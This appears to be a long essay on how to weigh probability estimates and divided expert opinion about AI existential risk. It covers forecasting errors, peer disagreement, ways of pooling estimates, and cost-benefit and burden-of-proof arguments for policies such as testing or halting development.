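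Errors also multiply when people reason in steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. He had imagined six hurdles with a 50% chance at each, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. He probably treated the hurdles as too independent, since a candidate who clears several is likely to be good at clearing them. But someone who ignored the hurdles would have overrated the many outsiders who led early polls and then fell behind. If each of six probabilities in a chain may be off by a factor of two, their product can be off by a factor of 64 in either direction.

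Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are accurate, because people copy each other. titotal imagines a prominent thinker putting the probability of some new danger at 5%, and others adjusting their guesses towards that number until it looks like the moderate view. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that the 2022 tournament's published medians will have the same effect, since forecasters who are rewarded for predicting each other's answers now have an obvious number to start from.

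titotal concludes that estimates of existential risk are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. That goes a little too far. Much of the spread lies between one in a million and one in 100 billion, and a government would treat those two numbers alike. The difference between 1% and 30% is small by comparison, at only a factor of 30, but it matters much more to what anyone should do.

People who defend using forecasts to guide policy point out that the alternative is usually a vague word. "Unlikely" can mean 20% to one official and 0.1% to another, and they may not notice that they disagree. Numbers also make changes of opinion visible. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, when some newspapers were still arguing that there would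 be no war. But those forecasters had troop movements to watch and a question that would be settled within months, so the example doesn't show that forecasters could do the same for AI extinction.

A better argument for using numbers is that they can expose mistakes in a person's own thinking. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down the American power grid, and says she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. Her current estimate should then be at least one in 100,000, which is 1% of one in a thousand. If she had said "very unlikely" each time, no one would have noticed the problem. Using numbers helps here even though she has little evidence for them.

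A probability estimate becomes dangerous when other people take it for a finding. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was not unreasonable, the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a general pattern in which experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, and policymakers then turn the numbers back into vague fears.

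Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI's progress can be useful, since forecasters can build up a track record on them, but forecasters can still give a precise probability for a poorly chosen event. When the two wrote, more than 1,300 people on Metaculus had together given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by scores on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% on that definition, but thought it gave a government very little information.

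They do not seem to have changed their minds since 2024. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they proposed treating AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, like electricity, rather than as a potentially superintelligent species. They restated that thesis five months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that people can misuse AI to do serious harm, but still want stronger justification for restrictions based on harms nobody has yet observed. They still list the 2024 essay as "foundational" in *At a glance*, a list of their most important writing with entries as recent as August 2026.

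### A range in place of a number

Perhaps it is a mistake to insist on a single probability. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who has to give one number will probably say 50% for drawing red from either urn, though they know far more about the first. Some statisticians and philosophers prefer imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief by a range. They would give 50% for the first urn and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second.

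A person who thinks in this way about AI might put the risk of existential catastrophe between 0.1% and 50%. They would agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the evidence does not single out any number, and with the forecasters that it counts against some numbers, including zero and 99.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this position when they remark that a forecaster's real belief tends to be a wide range. They also recommend a paper by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, which explains why two forecasts that give the same probability can have very different implications for a policymaker. A 10% estimate that rests on good evidence, and that most reasonable people would roughly accept, is a better guide than one with neither advantage.

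A range of probabilities may not tell anyone what to do. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is, and an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000 units. The measure prevents an expected loss of 0.1 units if the risk is 0.1%, the bottom of the range, and 50 units if it is 50%, the top. A measure that costs 0.05 units is worth having anywhere in the range, and one that costs 60 is never worth having. If the cost is between 0.1 and 50 units, the answer depends on which part of the range one believes. Most of the measures that people argue about probably fall there. Someone who plans for the worst is acting as if the risk were 50%, and so has to justify that figure.

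New evidence doesn't quickly narrow the range. Suppose researchers found evidence that was 100 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not. That would be far stronger evidence than the Hugging Face incident, yet it would only shift the range from 0.1–50% to 9–99%. A range that started at 0–100% would never narrow.

The ends of the range need reasons too, and a critic can ask why the bottom is 0.1% and not 0.01%. But a limit is easier to defend than an exact figure. To show that the risk is above 0.1%, one only has to show that no premise in the argument is very improbable, given the others. Showing that it is 10% and not 5% would take measurements that nobody has.

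## How far to defer to divided experts

People who can't calculate a risk can still ask what better-informed people think of it. Most people get most of their beliefs about medicine and astronomy from others. Better-informed people disagree about AI, so it helps to ask first why their agreement would have been evidence.

### Why agreement is evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how a group's reliability depends on its size. Suppose each member of a jury has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and nobody's mistakes depend on anybody else's. A majority of 11 such jurors is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Each juror is mediocre, but the majority goes wrong only if at least 51 people make the same mistake, which independent people rarely do. (The theorem also works in reverse. If each juror is right only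 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.)

Averaging numerical guesses improves accuracy in a similar way. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives the example of guessing how many sweets are in a jar. If the guesses scatter around the true number, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.

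Both results assume independent judgments. Suppose that on half of all questions the 101 jurors repeat a textbook they have all read, which is right 60% of the time, and that on the other half they judge for themselves. The majority is then right about 79% of the time, and even a million jurors couldn't raise this above 80%. AI researchers aren't fully independent either, because they learn the same methods and read the same papers, and many of them work for, or hope to work for, the same few companies. People who study AI risk also share a reading list, much of it by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If the members of either group agreed about the danger, that would be good evidence, but weaker than the size of the group suggests.

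In Condorcet's model, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on the margin. When each juror has a 60% chance of being right, each extra juror on one side multiplies that side's odds by 60/40, or 1.5. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a vote of 61 to 40 makes the majority's answer about 5,000 times as likely as the other. A vote of 51 to 50 makes it 1.5 times as likely, the same as asking a single juror. Such a close vote also casts doubt on the 60% figure, because 101 jurors that reliable would usually split about 61 to 40.

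Deep division among AI experts is therefore a poor guide to whether the danger is real, and a reason to doubt that they are reliable on this question. It isn't a reason to think the danger is small. Someone who stops worrying because the experts disagree is acting as if they had all agreed that there is no danger.

### Disagreement in a young field

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw the stronger conclusion that AI must be at a stage like alchemy, since experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They accept that immaturity usually makes a technology safe. When physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding it in detail. But AI companies can grow powerful systems without that kind of understanding.

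To show why expert disagreement about AI is alarming, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine physicists who can grow nuclear bombs without knowing how they work. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists warn that the radiation may kill distant civilians, and the other third call this ridiculous. Nobody in that world would find the disagreement comforting. The proportions match the split over AI between Hinton and Bengio, who warn of the danger, and LeCun, who dismisses it.

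They concede that disagreement doesn't prove their thesis, and claim only that it fits their view better than the view that AI is a mature field. That is true, but few of their critics think the field is mature. To estimate the risk, one has to compare an immature field building something deadly with one building something manageable. Researchers without a tested theory would probably disagree in either case. Suppose the chance of such disagreement is 90% if the danger is real and 70% if it isn't. Someone who gave the danger a 10% probability should then raise it to 12.5%. The disagreement could even be evidence against the danger, if a real danger would have convinced most experts by now.

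The history of technology supports part of their argument. Chemists and engineers disagreed about Drexler's self-copying machines, and no harm followed because nobody could build one. Steam power is a closer match to AI, since engineers built steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people, and engineers studied the wreckage and made better boilers. Building a powerful technology without understanding it is a good reason to expect accidents. But the amount of disagreement among experts has no bearing on whether humanity would get a second attempt after the first big accident.

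The Manhattan Project is a weaker comparison than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine agreement there about thermonuclear war, which concerns what governments might do with a weapon that worked as designed. That is closer to the risk of people misusing AI than to the risk of AI escaping control. The bomb's designers did face a question about an uncontrolled process, whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and they answered it with a calculation. AI researchers can't do the same for loss of control, and that inability is better evidence that the field is immature than the opinions of three prizewinners.

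### Who the experts are

How divided the experts look depends on whom one counts. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, quotes eleven well-known AI scientists and engineers. Bengio gave a probability of about 20% in 2023, Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% in 2024, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave more than 80% in 2023, up from about 20% two years earlier. But all eleven had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so the list shows that some eminent people are very worried but doesn't show what share of them are. A critic could compile a similar list of eminent sceptics, including LeCun and Andrew Ng.

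No profession is the obvious one to defer to. Machine-learning researchers know how training works, but many of them have barely thought about extinction. Superforecasters are careful with probabilities but mostly know less about AI. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Lewis describes a similar puzzle in philosophy. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on arguments about God, believe in God. The arguments may have convinced them, or they may have chosen the field because they already believed.

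The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how laypeople can choose between rival experts whose knowledge they lack. He suggested looking at each expert's arguments, qualifications and track record, any interests that might bias them, and how many other experts agree with them.

Laypeople who can't judge an argument's technical content can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Bengio said in 2023 that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, and that nobody had. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that other scientists dismiss the concerns without much counterargument. Their complaint is fair to some public remarks, but not to Thorstad, Gallow, or Barnett and colleagues, who answered the argument in detail. Goldman warned, however, that someone who replies quickly and smoothly may just be good at debating.

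Financial interests are easier to see. In September 2026 Huang said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. By then, demand for AI chips had made Nvidia worth $5.3 trillion. Huang replied that Nvidia would lose value if its products weren't safe. This gives him a reason to prevent failures that would frighten customers, but much less reason to look for the risk of a rare catastrophe, because looking would cost sales now and the catastrophe might never happen.

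People who warn about AI have interests too. A safety researcher might lose funding if everyone stopped worrying. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed calls for slower development. That makes them more believable because slowing down could cost them revenue, though new rules might also protect them from smaller competitors. A person with a strong bias can still be right. Someone who owns no Nvidia shares might also think extinction by 2030 is very unlikely, though they shouldn't put the probability at zero.

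LeCun's test is whether the experts build AI themselves. *Will AI kill everyone?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his claim that those who fear AGI most "are rarely the people who actually build AI models". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) Hinton and Bengio are awkward exceptions, as are the company researchers who gave estimates of 10% or more in the autumn of 2026.

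Hinton and LeCun are similarly qualified, and their forecasting records give little reason to trust one over the other. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. In January 2022 LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots could explain this about a year later. Hinton overestimated progress and LeCun underestimated it, on questions much closer to their own work than human extinction is.

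A 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for doubting such intuitions and Klein for admiring them, but they agreed that the expert must work in an environment regular enough to learn from and must have had long practice with prompt feedback. Chess masters and experienced firefighters meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or predict distant political events don't, even when they feel confident.

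Nobody's intuitions about AI extinction meet these conditions. Hinton has said that his figure of 10% to 20% is more a gut feeling than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Geo News reported that he also told CNN Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed. This is a good reply to Huang, but it applies equally to anyone confident of disaster.

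Kahneman and Klein also observed that professionals can be expert in some parts of their work and not in others, which suggests dividing the question into parts. Engineers who train models quickly see how the models misbehave, and security specialists learn from break-ins how well their defences hold. Lewis similarly proposes using one's own judgement to work out how the considerations fit together, but taking the weight of each from people who know about it. In his example, astronomers and the first rocket scientists agreed on the acceleration needed to leave the Earth, but the astronomers who called space travel impossible weren't experts on whether a rocket could produce that acceleration. Likewise, a machine-learning researcher might be right that training often fails and still have no special knowledge of whether governments would regain control afterwards.

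There may be no experts on the premises that matter most. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who have to make a decision must use rough and contested expert judgements anyway, and compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before the shuttle broke up in 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues warned against launching in cold weather, though they had no large statistical trials. The comparison is a little generous to AI researchers, because Boisjoly had seen damaged seals from earlier flights, while AI researchers have had no superintelligence to examine. But it shows that a judgement can be worth hearing even without good statistics.

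### When equals disagree

Suppose two experts do equally well on all of these tests. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers.

David Christensen and Adam Elga think that equally reliable people who disagree should move towards each other's views. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason to assume that the other made the mistake, so both should become much less sure of their answer.

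Lewis makes the same case with credences. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, his peer, is 40% confident. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%. If the two had similar arguments about 10,000 trees, the onlooker would make smaller errors by splitting the difference than by always siding with one of them. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same. Adam already used what he knows about the shape of the leaves to reach 80%, so he would count it twice if he also used it to resist moving to 60%.

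Thomas Kelly disagrees with splitting the difference. If the evidence supported 40% all along, Beatrice judged it correctly, and splitting the difference makes her less accurate just because Adam made a mistake. Once both have made up their minds, the rule gives 60% whatever the leaves look like. In his later work, Kelly accepts that a peer's opinion is evidence, but he thinks people should weigh it together with the original evidence.

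Beatrice judged correctly, but she can't tell that she did, because Adam feels just as sure. Kelly's view works better when people can recheck the evidence. If one friend calculates a share of $450 when the whole bill is less than that, the other doesn't need to compromise, and Christensen agrees. Few claims about superintelligence are that easy to check, so neither side can dismiss the other on these grounds.

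It is also hard to say who is a peer. *Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post, starts with someone who is exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as oneself and shares one's basic assumptions. Worried and sceptical experts often differ in those assumptions, for instance about how far to trust a theoretical argument. Elga noticed this problem in disputes such as the one about abortion, where opponents disagree about so many connected questions that neither has to regard the other as equally likely to be right.

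Yudkowsky and LeCun could each say this about the other. But if people count as peers only those who share their views on training and power, all their peers will agree with them. It is fairer to compare people by standards that don't depend on the disputed question, such as Goldman's last three. By those standards, Hinton and LeCun are nearly equal.

### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Lewis applies the argument about peers to almost everything. He thinks a person's own convictions should count for no more than a peer's, and for less than an expert's. He recommends finding the most plausible group of experts on a question and believing what they agree on. If they disagree, he says to "have little confidence in any answer."

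Lewis considers someone who knows that economists are deeply divided but becomes confident in one school of macroeconomics after months of careful study. To an outsider, one more partly trained person on one side barely changes the balance of opinion, and Lewis thinks the student should see it the same way. Someone who has read a few books about AI risk is in much the same position. If Lewis is right, most readers who follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice to study both sides and judge the arguments will end up more confident than they should be.

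Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) asks when an outsider can expect to do better than the experts. He looks at how the experts are rewarded for being right. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can make money by correcting it. But he thought that the Bank of Japan had kept money too tight for years, at enormous cost, and that nobody inside it stood to gain by changing the policy. He sided with economists who criticized the policy on their blogs. Japan's economy did better after the bank changed course in 2013, though economists still argue about how much of that was due to the bank.

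Lewis asks people who dismiss experts in this way, "How are you better?" Experts misled by bad incentives can still be more reliable than an amateur. For example, a drug company wants evidence that its drug works, but that evidence is easier to get if the drug actually works. Lewis says that even people with a reputation for being right against the consensus are like venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still mostly fail.

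Yudkowsky's point about incentives has some force for AI. Companies earn money by releasing models, and nobody earns any by correctly estimating the chance of extinction. This is a good reason to discount confident reassurance from the industry. But it doesn't show that the danger is large, and Yudkowsky gets no more feedback on extinction than anyone else.

Lewis accepts that some subjects have no real experts, and thinks his own field, catastrophic biological risks, may be one. For such subjects, he recommends imagining several equally reasonable people working on the question and asking whether they would agree. With AI, such people already exist, and they disagree.

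He also suggests that people who believe they have an argument the experts have missed should test it by publishing it and seeing whether the experts change their minds. Yudkowsky has been publishing his for about two decades, with mixed results. Hinton and Bengio became publicly alarmed late in their careers, and the median in the AI Impacts surveys has risen. But the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates hardly changed their views after weeks of discussion. The argument has won over enough distinguished scientists that it probably has no obvious hole, but if it settled the matter, it should have persuaded more of the sceptics.

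The best-known objection to Lewis's position is that it defeats itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept so strong a rule, so a modest person should defer to them and give it up. Lewis admits that his defence is incomplete. He points out that milder rules lead to a similar circularity, and he asks people to be modest about everything except modesty. This awkward exception is a reason to treat the opinions of others as important evidence without letting them decide the whole question.

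Even the strong form of modesty doesn't lead to a probability near zero when able people disagree. Lewis puts the probability that God exists at 10%. He largely discounts the billions of believers, because most didn't form their beliefs independently, and the philosophers of religion, because of selection effects. He gives heavy weight to the tendency of well-informed people towards atheism, but stays well above zero because some very capable people are religious. The same approach to AI would discount safety researchers because they chose a subject that worried them, and chip makers because they want to sell chips, but it would still rule out both 0% and 99.5%.

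### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton follows something like Lewis's method. In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was "more than 50 percent" (quoted in Yudkowsky and Soares's list of experts), but that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. He said that a figure of 10% to 20% "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know". Lewis would call the higher figure Hinton's credence by his own lights and the lower one his credence all things considered.

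Deferring this far is defensible if the people Hinton knows are good judges of the question. They are unlikely to be a representative sample, since a famous AI scientist presumably knows many other AI scientists. According to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*, he described himself differently in Vienna in 2026, saying that deniers put the probability at zero, prophets of doom put it at 99%, and reasonable people like him think it is significant. Being in the middle doesn't make a position more likely to be true, because the middle moves whenever somebody at one end becomes more extreme. His reason in 2024 was better, because it relied on the opinions of people whose judgement he could assess.

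Lewis would prefer Hinton to lead with the higher number. He thinks people should usually publish the credence they hold before adjusting for others' views, and keep the adjusted one for their own use. Otherwise anyone who combines the published figures will count some opinions twice. Suppose three experts' own estimates are 50%, 10% and 1%, which average about 20%. If the first defers to the others and reports 20%, the published figures average about 10%, because the two lower opinions count both directly and through the first expert's adjustment.

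Hinton's public estimate of 10% to 20% already takes other experts' views into account, so it is a mistake to average it with LeCun's view as if each man had reported only his own judgement. But Hinton should give that estimate to a minister who asks what he believes, all things considered. It would be best to publish both that estimate and the higher one based on his own judgement alone.

### Combining the numbers

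Pooling means using a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance of catastrophe and another gives 1%. The ordinary average is 25.5%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1 and 1/99, and the square root of their product is about 0.1005. Converted back into a probability, this is 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9%. Both methods give the experts equal weight, but the first result is nearly three times the second.

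The gap grows as the sceptic becomes more confident. In the table, the other expert always says 50%.

| Sceptic's estimate | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 1% | 25.5% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 25% | 1% |
| One in a million | 25% | 0.1% |
| 0% | 25% | 0% |

The ordinary average never falls below 25%, however good the sceptic's reasons are. The geometric mean falls to 0% if one person says 0%, whatever the others say, so Huang could bring it to 0% by repeating what he told CBS News and extending the date.

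The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of giving the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after combining the experts' estimates. Suppose both experts learn of evidence that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Bayes' rule moves them from 50% and 1% to 75% and about 3%. The geometric mean of their new odds corresponds to 23%, and updating the old combined estimate of 9% also gives 23%. The ordinary average of their new estimates is 39%, but updating the old average of 25.5% gives 51%.

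The right formula for combining experts' estimates depends on why they disagree. If their estimates differ because of random error, like readings from two imperfect thermometers, the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice. If each expert has a different theory and only one theory can be right, the ordinary average makes more sense. For example, if one theory implies a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other implies 1%, a person who considers the theories equally likely should put the chance at 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1% = 25.5%.

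With AI the disagreement looks more like a clash of theories, since Field found that experts fall into two clusters. Lewis also remarks that when experts form separate camps, positions between them become less plausible. That favours the ordinary average, but the 25.5% then reflects uncertainty about whether the danger is very large or very small, rather than anyone's belief that it is moderate. Someone with good reason to trust one camp more shouldn't give the two equal weight.

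### The chance that an argument is wrong

People don't have to choose between judging an argument and listening to experts. Someone who finds an argument convincing can treat the experts who reject it as evidence that it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that makes room for this:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe, X, if the argument is sound, A, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. An argument by itself gives only P(X|A), because it can't fully account for the possibility that it is flawed.

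Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very low estimates, such as a report's estimate that some disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

One flaw in a thousand is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many errors never lead to a retraction. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had mistakes in about 11% of their statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to physics experiments. It mentions a talk in which the physicist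 Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone might think that catastrophe is 90% likely if Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, and 3% likely if it is unsound, since AI could cause a catastrophe in another way. If the argument has a 40% chance of being sound, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.6, or about 38%. With a 10% chance, it is about 12%.

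A reader can think fairly well of an argument and still give it only a 40% chance of being sound. Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in the general theory of how intelligent agents behave, 60% confident that it fits the AI systems people will build, and 99% confident in the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives the argument about a 42% chance of being sound. Calculation errors were a serious worry in risk assessments for particle colliders, but with AI nearly all the doubt is about the theory and whether it applies.

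The same rule applies to arguments that AI is safe. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if one such argument is sound and 20% if it isn't, because the case for danger would then have no rebuttal. The table compares this argument with the argument for catastrophe.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Risk, given the argument for catastrophe | Risk, given the argument for safety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% |
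| 40% | 38% | 12% |
| 90% | 81% | 2% |

A person with 40% confidence in the argument for safety reaches about the same risk estimate as one with 10% confidence in the argument for catastrophe. Extreme estimates require much more confidence. An optimist must be more than 95% sure that the argument for safety is sound to put the overall risk below 1%. Even if the argument for catastrophe would, if sound, make disaster 99.5% likely, a pessimist must be about 95% sure of it to put the risk at 95%. That much confidence is hard to justify in an argument that many capable people have studied and rejected.

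Ord and colleagues add that a second, independent argument can reduce the remaining doubt. If two arguments for safety each have a 40% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 16%. Sceptics have several arguments, but these could fail together. LeCun relies on gradual progress, and Barnett and colleagues on direct control over training, but both expect people to notice and correct faults before the damage becomes permanent. OpenAI's failure to act on a May 2026 warning before the July break-in is a reason to doubt both arguments.

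## Deciding while experts disagree

Believing that a danger is probable is different from having a reason to act on it. Drivers wear seat belts although hardly any of them expect to crash on a given trip, and a villager who is certain that the river will flood may still refuse to buy sandbags full of holes. Similarly, a government could doubt that AI will cause an existential catastrophe and still have good reason to take precautions. It could also expect a catastrophe and have no reason to pass a law that would not reduce the risk.

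### Weighing the benefit against the cost

The standard rule in economics is to adopt a measure when its expected benefit exceeds its cost. For a measure against a catastrophe, that means acting when

probability × loss × share of the risk removed > cost

Suppose a government values eight billion lives at $1 million each, a total of $8,000 trillion, and is considering two measures. Outside testing of the most capable AI systems would cost $10 billion and remove a thousandth of the risk. A long international halt to their development would cost $100 trillion in lost growth, roughly the world economy's annual output, and remove a fifth of the risk. All these figures are invented, and a catastrophe in which people lost control but nobody died would need a separate value.

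The table gives the expected benefit of each measure at three probabilities. The lowest probability is close to the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament, and 5% was the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

| Probability of catastrophe | Testing (costs $10 billion) | Halt (costs $100 trillion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | $32 billion: worth it | $6.4 trillion: not worth it |
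| 5% | $400 billion: worth it | $80 trillion: not worth it |
| 30% | $2.4 trillion: worth it | $480 trillion: worth it |

Testing is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.125%, and the halt is worth its cost only if it is above 6.25%. Two officials who put the risk at 0.4% and 5% should therefore both support testing and oppose the halt, despite their twelvefold disagreement. An official who puts it at 30% should support both measures.

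Experts also disagree about the effects of a halt. If it removed half of the risk instead of a fifth, it would be worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe above 2.5%, so the official at 5% would support the halt without raising that estimate. If a halt would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI development to do, a higher probability of catastrophe would strengthen the case against it. They add in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people would forgo under such restrictions, or quantify the harm of violating a principle of liberal democracy.

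A measure can also pass the test and still be a poor use of money if something else would do more good. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI, while some continue to work on alignment. It relied partly on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, which METR's findings at Anthropic have since undermined. But money is still limited. At 0.4%, testing returns about three dollars for each dollar spent, and a government could probably find vaccination programmes that return more.

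### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The rule has a well-known weakness. Suppose someone estimates that ten thousand trillion people could be born if humanity survives. A measure that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives on average. A government that reasoned this way would have to spend money on every proposed extinction threat unless it could show that the threat's probability was below about one in a trillion.

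Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor also refer to Pascal in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think this kind of reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community and convinces some people that existential risk should be society's top priority whatever its probability.

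One proposed solution is to ignore very small probabilities. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything below one in 10,000 as zero, since that was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, and such men do not worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on the period over which it is measured. A 0.4% risk spread evenly over 75 years is forty times Buffon's threshold, but the risk in any single year is about one in 19,000, so a government that considered only the year ahead would ignore it every year.

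A better reason to distrust tiny probabilities is that nobody can tell whether acting on them would help or harm. A measure with a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction might have the same chance of causing it.

The Pascal objection has much less force against an estimate of 10%. People often act on 10% chances when the stakes are ordinary, as Hinton's bus passengers would, and this is generally considered reasonable. The case for acting also doesn't depend on trillions of future people. At 10%, the halt in the example has an expected benefit of $160 trillion, counting only people alive today. Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection, that nobody has provided enough evidence to justify the 10%.

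They also warn that, with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk would lead governments to consider drastic measures such as stopping AI development. Whether a 1% risk justifies stopping depends on what stopping would cost and achieve. In the example, a 1% risk gives the halt an expected benefit of $16 trillion, less than a sixth of its cost. A government that accepted the 1% estimate would have good reason to spend far more on safety but could still reject the halt.

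### Who has to prove their case

A court that can't settle a question from the evidence decides against the side with the burden of proof. Neither side can yet prove its case about AI, so who has the burden may determine what governments do.

Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who would restrict freedom. A ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, would take something valuable from particular people and companies because of a danger that many reasonable people doubt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a measure should meet a higher standard of proof if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

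Their best historical example is encryption. The US government once feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. The example shows that a government can greatly misjudge a new technology, and that the mistake would have harmed the public. But it is less relevant to a danger that might be permanent, because a government that regretted allowing encryption could have tried something else.

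The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, places the burden of proof on developers. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Early signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, says the proposal is not a ban in the usual sense. He describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its own developers, has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

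If experts never agree, Narayanan and Kapoor's principle lets development continue, while the Statement's signatories would keep superintelligence prohibited. A sceptical minority could therefore block restrictions on a deadly technology under the principle, and a worried minority could block a harmless one under the prohibition. Narayanan and Kapoor think expert consensus on AI risk is unlikely, so if they are right, the prohibition might never end.

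The best reason for putting the burden on governments is that their power to restrict people is hard to limit once fear is enough to justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop. Would they ban open models, require approval for every new model, or restrict researchers' movement between countries? If supporters can't answer, we can reasonably expect their demands to grow as AI improves.

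The best reason for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they create the risk and profit from it, while everyone else shares the danger. They also have most of the evidence. A drug company likewise has to show that its drug is safe before selling it, rather than leaving doctors to prove that it is poisonous. Extinction is also irreversible, whereas a government can lift a mistaken prohibition after some delay in AI's benefits.

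The comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a company can test a drug on a few thousand volunteers, but nobody knows how to run a small trial of a superintelligence. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made a similar objection to the Statement. He couldn't see how research would continue if superintelligence had to be "proven safe" first. He also argued that enforcing the prohibition would require a global body whose powers would be more alarming than the problem.

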